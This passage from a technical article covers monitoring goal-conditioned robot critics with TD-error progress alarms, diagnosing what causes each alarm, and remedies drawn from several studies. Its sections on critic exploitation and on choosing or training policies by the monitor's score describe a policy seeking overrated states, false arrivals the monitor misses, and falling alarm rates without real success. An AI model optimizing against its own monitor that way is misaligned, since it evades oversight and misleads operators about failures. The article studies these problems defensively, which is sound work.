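The monitor is equally good in every row. At a failure rate of 1%, an operator would respond to about nine alarms for each real failure. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.65%, which requires at least 154 successful calibration rollouts under the conformal rule. A stricter threshold would also catch fewer failures, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall even further.

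Whether 11% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot only pauses and replans, eight unnecessary pauses may be worth it to catch one failure. If each alarm calls a person to the site, operators will probably start ignoring the alarms.

### From imitation to critic exploitation

Most of the policies in these tests learned by imitating demonstrations. They fail because a scene is unfamiliar or a movement goes wrong, and they don't choose actions to improve the score used to monitor them. In critic exploitation, however, the robot seeks out states that the critic overrates, including false arrivals, which a progress monitor can miss entirely. The detection rates above may therefore overstate how often a monitor would catch failures in robots that optimize a critic.

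None of these studies monitors a goal-conditioned critic, and none raises an alarm based on TD errors. The closest evidence comes from Bagatella and Martius, who found that failed runs contained more states whose value had not risen 15 steps later. Their planner optimized the critic, but they compared completed runs and did not test an alarm.

Simulation allows a more direct test. For the maze robot, a builder could leave the area around some walls out of the critic's training data, so that false shortcuts are likely to appear there. The simulator can compute the true distance to the goal at every step, so the builder can identify the start of each failure as the point where the robot stopped getting closer, without labelling by hand. The builder would then compare the shortfall with a timeout scaled to the initial prediction, both at a 5% false-alarm rate, on goals and mazes not used for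 calibration.

Repeating the test with a stronger search would measure how optimization affects detection. The robot could choose among 4, then 20, then 100 candidate routes rated by the same critic. If the detection rate falls as the number of routes grows, the search is selecting routes with errors that the monitor misses, and results from a robot that searches less would overstate how well the monitor works.

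## Interpreting alarms and silence

An alarm from a progress monitor means that a run has fallen further behind the critic's predictions than almost every calibration rollout did. The cause may be an error in the critic, bad luck, a necessary detour or wait, an actor (the network that chooses actions) that doesn't follow its critic, a change in the robot or its surroundings, or a goal that the robot can't reach. Each cause calls for a different response. Silence is ambiguous too, because several kinds of failure leave the progress shortfall near zero.

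### Bad luck

The simplest way to check an alarm is to repeat the run. Take the monitor that catches 64% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%, on a robot that fails in 1% of its runs. After one alarm, the probability of a real failure is 11%. If the robot repeats the run and the alarm sounds again, the probability rises to 62%. This assumes that a real fault persists, that the monitor has the same 64% chance of catching it again, and that false alarms on the two runs are independent.

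False alarms are not independent if their cause lasts. For example, a person standing in the corridor can delay two trips in a row. A second alarm therefore makes a brief chance event an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify which lasting cause is responsible.

The signs of the TD errors within the run also help distinguish a stuck robot from a slippery floor. The errors are all positive when the robot is stuck, but on the slippery floor ten positive errors in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the robot can safely continue, a few more steps may settle the question without a second trip.

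### Detours and waits

A detour doesn't trigger an alarm if the critic's prediction accounts for it. In simulated navigation tests, Eysenbach and colleagues observed an agent that temporarily moved away from its goal to get through a hallway. A correct critic's predicted time falls throughout such a detour, even though the straight-line distance grows. If the agent finds a door closed, the predicted time may jump from 10 steps to 40 and then fall by one per step along the new route. A single jump followed by normal progress suggests that new information changed the prediction, not that the agent is stuck.

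Waiting is harder to distinguish from being stuck. Suppose the robot needs a lift that has a 10% chance of arriving at each step. The average wait is 10 steps, and a correct critic's prediction stays constant until the lift comes. Each step of waiting gives a TD error of +1 and the arrival gives −9, so the errors average zero. But on about one trip in eight, the lift takes more than 20 steps and the shortfall reaches 20.

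The robot's commands help distinguish waiting from being stuck, because a waiting robot commands no movement, while a robot at a wall commands forward movement and stays where it is. A signal from the lift or door is more reliable. If waits are common, the calibration rollouts should include them, although this raises the alarm threshold and will delay the detection of real stalls.

### Why a monitor should not require steady progress

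Even a successful run rarely makes progress at every step. On the slippery floor, a correct critic's prediction falls at each of the first ten steps in only about 1 in 1,000 runs.

Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case from human video in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*. They used recordings from head-mounted cameras, divided into short actions such as cutting a carrot. A video network, V-JEPA 2.1, converted each clip into a list of numbers called a latent. For 2,000 recorded sequences of each length, they tested whether the latents moved steadily closer to the final action's latent.

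| Actions in the sequence | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences that moved steadily closer | 100% | 51% | 19% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Expected if the order were random | 100% | 50% | 17% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The bottom row, calculated here for comparison, shows the chance of a steady decrease if the actions were in random order. This chance is 1/n!, where n is the number of actions between the first and the last. The calculation leaves out the first and last actions because the 100% for three actions suggests that the test did too. The recorded sequences did barely better than chance.

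The comparison with chance suggests that this distance contains very little information about progress, although Jun and colleagues conclude that people routinely move away from a goal before returning to it. Their other measurements support the first explanation, because they show that the latents reflect the scene more than the action. Two clips from the same recording had closer latents (an average distance of 0.17 if adjacent and 0.21 if far apart) than two clips of the same action from different recordings (0.26).

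The result concerns a distance between latents, not a learned time-to-goal, and each step is a whole human action, so it doesn't show how often a good critic's prediction would rise on a successful run. It is a reason not to use an arbitrary distance as a measure of progress, or to raise an alarm whenever that distance grows. A designer should first check how the score behaves on successful runs.

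### An actor that does not follow its critic

The actor can choose a bad action even when the critic is right. To check for this, the designer compares the critic's rating of the robot's action with its ratings of other actions in the same state. If the critic predicts 6 remaining steps after a left turn and 9 after driving forward, and the robot drives forward, the actor isn't choosing the action the critic rates better. A small gap between the ratings is weak evidence of a bad choice, because the best-rated of many sampled actions is usually overrated. The designer can use the gaps on successful runs as a baseline.

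Another check replaces the actor with a search that uses the same critic. Bagatella and Martius did this in their object-pushing task, where the actor reached 8.3% of goals and a planner with the same critic reached 69.3%. The critic evidently contained enough information to reach most goals. But the planner also looked 15 steps ahead, so the result doesn't show whether the actor had learned poorly or had become stuck in shallow local optima of the critic. A one-step search can distinguish these explanations. If it gets stuck where the actor did, the critic is at fault there.

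### Changed dynamics or sensors

If alarms begin to occur on trips to many different goals, the operator can check whether the cause is local, such as a wall, or slows the robot everywhere, such as a worn wheel. To do this, the operator sends the robot to an open area and commands ten steps forward. If the robot covers the full distance, the problem is probably local to the place where the alarm sounded.

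A frozen critic also provides a simple sensor test. The designer records its predictions for several fixed goals while the robot stands at its charging dock. If the predictions at the dock later change, the inputs must have changed, because the network has not. The cause may be a dirty camera or different lighting.

Hindy and colleagues show that the order in which several monitors raise alarms can identify the cause. In their simulation, an aircraft taxied along a runway while a network estimated its position and heading from camera images. One monitor tested whether the images had changed over time, and another tested whether the estimates had. When the researchers added noise to the images, the image monitor raised its alarm after 15.5 samples on average and the estimate monitor after 26.2. At a new airport, the estimate monitor raised its alarm first, after an average of 16.4 samples,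 and the image monitor followed at 22.7. Both monitors eventually reacted to both changes, but the order of their alarms identified the cause correctly every time. With a third monitor for brightness, the order was right for 89% of brightness changes.

The diagnosis mattered because the wrong repair could be almost useless. The table gives the mean squared error of the network's estimates, which was 0.17 before either repair.

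| Response | Noisy camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Replace the sensor | 0.175 | 0.759 |
| Retrain with more weight on recent images | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Retrain with equal weight on all images | 0.549 | 0.430 |

These monitors compare conditions across many runs. An operator can use them to explain a series of alarms, but not to find out why the robot has stopped on a particular trip.

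### A goal that the robot cannot reach

If the predicted time stays near its maximum, the goal may be unreachable or too far away for the critic to represent. A recorded trip to the goal from the same state is the best evidence that the robot can reach it, provided nothing relevant has changed since.

Without such a trip, the designer can use a separate feasibility evaluator. The one built by Zhao and colleagues learns a distribution over the number of steps D that the policy needs to reach a target g from a state s. Its update rule is

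D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends anywhere else. Adding the probabilities of all outcomes up to τ steps gives the chance of arrival within τ steps. If the target is impossible, each update moves the estimate further toward infinity.

The evaluator differs from an ordinary critic in its training goals. If every goal came from later in the same run, the evaluator would miss the same errors as the critic it checks. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of the goals from the same run, a quarter from other runs of the same task, and a quarter from the agent's own subgoal generator. For the maze robot, goals from other runs would include rooms behind a door that has since locked.

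The evaluator used in the experiments had only 16 bins, so it couldn't distinguish a goal 40 steps away from an impossible one. An evaluator can also wrongly reject a reachable goal, which may lead the agent to choose a riskier one.

Some goals trigger alarms only because they are too strict. Zhao and colleagues prove that a goal defined as a set of states is unreachable only if every state in the set is unreachable. An operator can therefore remove requirements from the goal and query the evaluator again. For the robot arm that moved a cube to its target without matching the rest of the snapshot, the evaluator might reject the complete snapshot but accept the set of all states with the cube in place. The alarm would then likely be due to how the goal was specified.

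### An error in the critic

The most direct check for critic error is Bagatella and Martius's sampling test, which uses a dynamics model to look for a nearby state that the critic rates as better. If no sampled action lowers the predicted time to the goal, the robot is probably at a local optimum.

If 5% of the possible actions lead to a better-rated state, a sample of 20 random actions misses them all 36% of the time, and a sample of 100 misses them all 0.6% of the time. A robot without a dynamics model can try a few random movements instead, where this is safe. Eysenbach and colleagues added random noise to their agent's movements after noticing that it got stuck at corners in two simple mazes. If random movements free the robot, the trap was shallow, though the cause may have been a physical snag rather than an error in the critic.

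A designer can also compare several critics trained separately to predict the same policy. Suppose that at the wall, three critics predict 3 steps and two predict 31. There is only one true value, so at least one critic is wrong by 14 steps or more, but the comparison doesn't show which one. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because the critics may all have the same error.

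### Planning further ahead

A robot stuck at a local optimum of the critic may escape by planning over more steps. Bagatella and Martius analyze a planner that looks H steps ahead and maximizes the critic's value at the last step. They prove that, from a local optimum of depth k, the planner cannot find a higher-value state if H is at most k, but finds one if H exceeds the depth of every local optimum. An ordinary actor behaves like a planner with H = 1, so any local optimum can trap it.

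The proofs assume a perfect dynamics model and a perfect search. The second result also requires a deterministic world and a robot that carries out the whole plan before it replans. Most planners replan after each step, so the second result doesn't cover them.

A longer horizon also gives the planner more chances to exploit errors in the dynamics model. Bagatella and Martius planned 30 steps ahead for exploration but only 10 or 15 for reaching goals, because such errors caused more problems when reaching goals. They also discarded plans whose predicted outcomes were too uncertain.

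### Replacing long predictions with chains of short ones

Some errors extend far beyond a planner's horizon. For these, Bagatella and Martius recompute the value from a graph of recorded states. They sample up to 1,000 states, favouring sparsely visited regions, and link pairs of them using the critic's values. They then remove as many of the links with the longest predicted distances as they can while keeping the robot connected to its goal. The new value is the product of the short-range values along the shortest route. With a reward of 1 on arrival, each value is γ raised to a number of steps, so multiplying the values adds the steps.

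The table gives the success rates for the actor, for planning with the original critic and for planning with the graph-based values.

| Environment | Actor | Planning | Planning with graph values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 14.4% | 30.1% | 70.5% |
| Room with buttons | 26.7% | 23.2% | 41.0% |
| Object pushing | 8.3% | 69.3% | 64.7% |
| Kitchen | 11.0% | 37.9% | 36.5% |

The graph helped in the maze and the button room, where trips are long. In the other two tasks, the benefit came from planning, and the graph made little difference. The results are averages over nine training runs, with wide uncertainty. In the maze, the 90% interval was 21% to 41% for planning alone and 63% to 81% with the graph.

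The graph still relies on the critic for its short links. If the critic predicts two steps between cells on opposite sides of a wall, that false shortcut stays in the graph because it is too short to be pruned. The method is better suited to a false prediction of 12 steps when a chain of shorter, correct links leads through the corridor.

Both kinds of planning are much slower than the actor, which could choose more than 100 actions per second while the planners chose between 0.3 and 3. A robot could therefore use the actor normally and switch to planning after an alarm. Planning would need its own calibration rollouts, because the existing threshold was calibrated on runs of the actor.

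### Rejecting impossible targets

An agent that sets its own subgoals should reject an impossible target and generate another. Zhao and colleagues found that rejection helped both planners that choose one subgoal at a time and planners that build a whole chain. If the evaluator rejects every proposal, the agent can explore at random.

They also tested an agent that trains its critic on imagined next states. The evaluator rejected imagined states that the agent could not reach in one step, which kept them out of the critic's training data. This made the critic's values more accurate and improved task performance. Rejection can therefore prevent some critic errors as well as limit their effects. All of these experiments used small grids, where the researchers could compute exactly which targets were reachable.

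### Silence after a false arrival

When a false arrival ends a run, the log looks like that of a success, because the run stops before the shortfall can grow.

The checks for critic error can miss this case too. The sampling test looks for a state elsewhere with a higher value. If the critic gives the false arrival the highest possible value, no such state exists, so the test doesn't count the false arrival as a local optimum. Planning further ahead doesn't help either, because no plan can reach a state with a higher value.

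The remedy is a goal check that doesn't use the critic. In Eysenbach and colleagues' navigation experiments, the simulator ended the episode when the agent came within one metre of its goal. Zhao and colleagues also give each target a separate test of whether a state satisfies it. A real robot could use its position on a map, a marker at the goal or a contact sensor. A check that compares the current camera image with a goal image is less independent if the critic uses the same camera.

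If someone has to verify arrivals by hand, checking a random sample may be enough to discover false reports. If 2% of reported arrivals are false, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one false report.

### States that look the same to the critic

Suppose two floors of a building have identical corridors and the robot's goal is on the first floor. If the robot starts on the second floor and its sensors can't tell the floors apart, the critic receives the same inputs as on a correct trip. Its predictions fall normally, and the run ends in a false arrival at the corresponding spot on the second floor. No calculation on these predictions can reveal the mistake, because they match those from a successful run.

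The states may also differ in the sensor readings but not in the critic's internal representation. Jun and colleagues measured latents that reflected the scene more strongly than the action, which suggests how this could happen. In a kitchen, such a representation might hardly distinguish a kettle that is on from one that is off.

To find out which problem is present, the designer can train a small classifier to distinguish pairs of states that need different predictions. If the classifier fails on the raw sensor readings, the robot needs another measurement, such as a floor number or a record of its earlier movements. If it succeeds on the readings but fails on the critic's internal activations, the information is lost inside the network, and the critic needs retraining.

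### Errors that several critics share

A monitor that uses the same critic as the robot shares all of that critic's errors. A second critic helps only where its errors are different. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks with separate weights on the same data and with the same loss. The ensemble raised success by 10 to 20% for goals at least ten steps away, so the networks' errors can't have been identical. But they didn't measure how often all the networks were wrong together.

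Training critics on the same data can make joint errors far more common. Suppose each of five critics is wrong about 10% of routes. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong about one route in 100,000. Now suppose the training data omit a wall on 5% of routes, so every critic is wrong about those routes, and the remaining errors are independent. Each critic is still wrong about 10% of routes, but all five are wrong about one in 20. On those routes, the log shows close agreement between the critics and no shortfall during the approach to the wall.

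In simulation, the designer can measure this by comparing each critic's estimate with the true distance and counting the routes where all of them are wrong. On a real robot, the monitoring critic should learn from different runs or sensors than the acting critic. For example, if the acting critic uses camera images, the monitoring critic could use a laser scanner.

Keeping the monitoring critic out of action selection also helps. A robot that chooses actions by the average prediction of five critics tends to favor states where that average is too optimistic. A sixth critic that isn't used to choose actions is less likely to be wrong in those states, although any gaps in the training data affect it too.

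### A critic that keeps learning

Some robots continue to train their critics after deployment. This training reduces the TD errors on recent data, which the monitor relies on. Suppose a worn wheel makes the robot slip on half its attempts to move, so that a 40-step trip now takes 80. At first, the shortfall averages 40 per trip and the monitor raises alarms. As the critic learns from the new trips, its prediction rises to 80 and the average shortfall returns to zero, even though the wheel is still worn.

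A stuck robot can produce the same effect. If a binned critic trains on repeated attempts to drive through a wall, its prediction there climbs to the last bin. Further steps against the wall then produce no TD error, so anyone who looks only at recent TD errors will think the fault has gone away.

The operator can tell the difference by using a copy of the critic frozen before deployment, because that copy's shortfall stays high. The operator should also track trip times and independently checked success rates. The monitor must compute each TD error before the critic learns from that transition. For example, if the critic predicts 6.5 steps at the teleporter and the trip takes 11, the error is 4.5. If an update first moves the prediction a fifth of the way to 11, making it 7.4, the recorded error is only 3.6.

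Further training is not a reliable fix either. Bagatella and Martius tried to remove local optima by fine-tuning their critics with a penalty on the values at those points. The results depended heavily on the training settings, and the critics often became too pessimistic.

### Choosing policies by the monitor's score

A designer who chooses the policy with the fewest alarms may be choosing one whose failures the monitor misses. Suppose two policies each fail in 10% of runs. One fails by pushing against walls, which the monitor usually detects, and the other by false arrival, which it misses. The second policy triggers fewer alarms, even though it fails just as often and its failures are harder to notice.

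Training a policy to reduce its shortfall is worse, because the monitor then no longer provides a separate check. After k steps, the shortfall is k + d(k) − d(0), where d is the predicted time-to-goal. For a given start and number of steps, the policy can change only d(k), so it minimizes the shortfall by reaching states where the critic predicts the shortest remaining time, whether or not the prediction is right. This is the same incentive that causes critic exploitation.

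A search can make results worse when its score is only weakly related to success. An experiment by Jun and colleagues shows this, although it involved no alarm. They had a model fill in the actions between a given start and goal, and recordings of the person's actual head movements made its predictions much more accurate. When they instead searched for the head movements whose predicted outcome was closest to the goal in latent distance, the model did worse at every sequence length than a version that used no head movements. Across recorded sequences, latent distance explained only 0.3% of the variation in the accuracy of the predicted actions.

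In deployment, a falling alarm rate is a warning sign if the independently checked success rate stays the same. The designer can check whether the monitor still works by planting faults in the critic and testing the new policy in simulation. The designer can also compare the monitor with a second one that was not used in training or selection.

### A consistent critic for the wrong goal

A critic that is accurate and consistent about the wrong goal triggers no alarm. If an operator sends the maze robot to the wrong room, the shortfall stays near zero, separately trained critics give similar values, and the robot does reach that room. Even an independent position check passes if it reads the goal from the same incorrect instruction. Only comparing the goal with what the operator wanted can reveal the mistake, for example by asking a person to confirm it or checking it against the original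 work order.

### From observed pattern to next check

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed positive and negative TD errors | Bad luck | Repeat the trip |
| One jump in predicted time, then normal progress | Blocked route | Compare with a map or door signal |
| Flat prediction, no movement commanded | Necessary wait | Check the lift or door |
| Flat prediction, another action rated better | Actor does not follow critic | Search one step ahead with the same critic |
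| Flat prediction, no better-rated state nearby | Local optimum in the critic | Compare separate critics; plan further ahead |
| Prediction near its maximum | Unreachable, distant or overly strict goal | Query a feasibility evaluator; loosen the goal |
| Steady, slow growth in shortfall | Slow robot, or critic of a faster policy | Compare with successful runs |
| Alarms on trips to many goals | Changed dynamics or sensors | Drive in an open area; compare predictions at the dock |
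| Normal log, but the robot is not at its goal | False arrival, lookalike states or shared errors | Check position independently; use another sensor |
| TD errors shrink, but trips stay slow | Critic updated during deployment | Compute the shortfall with a frozen copy |
| Fewer alarms, but no more successes | Policy chosen by the monitor's score | Plant faults; use a separate monitor |
| Genuine arrival at the goal entered, but not where the operator wanted | Wrong goal | Compare the goal with the original request |
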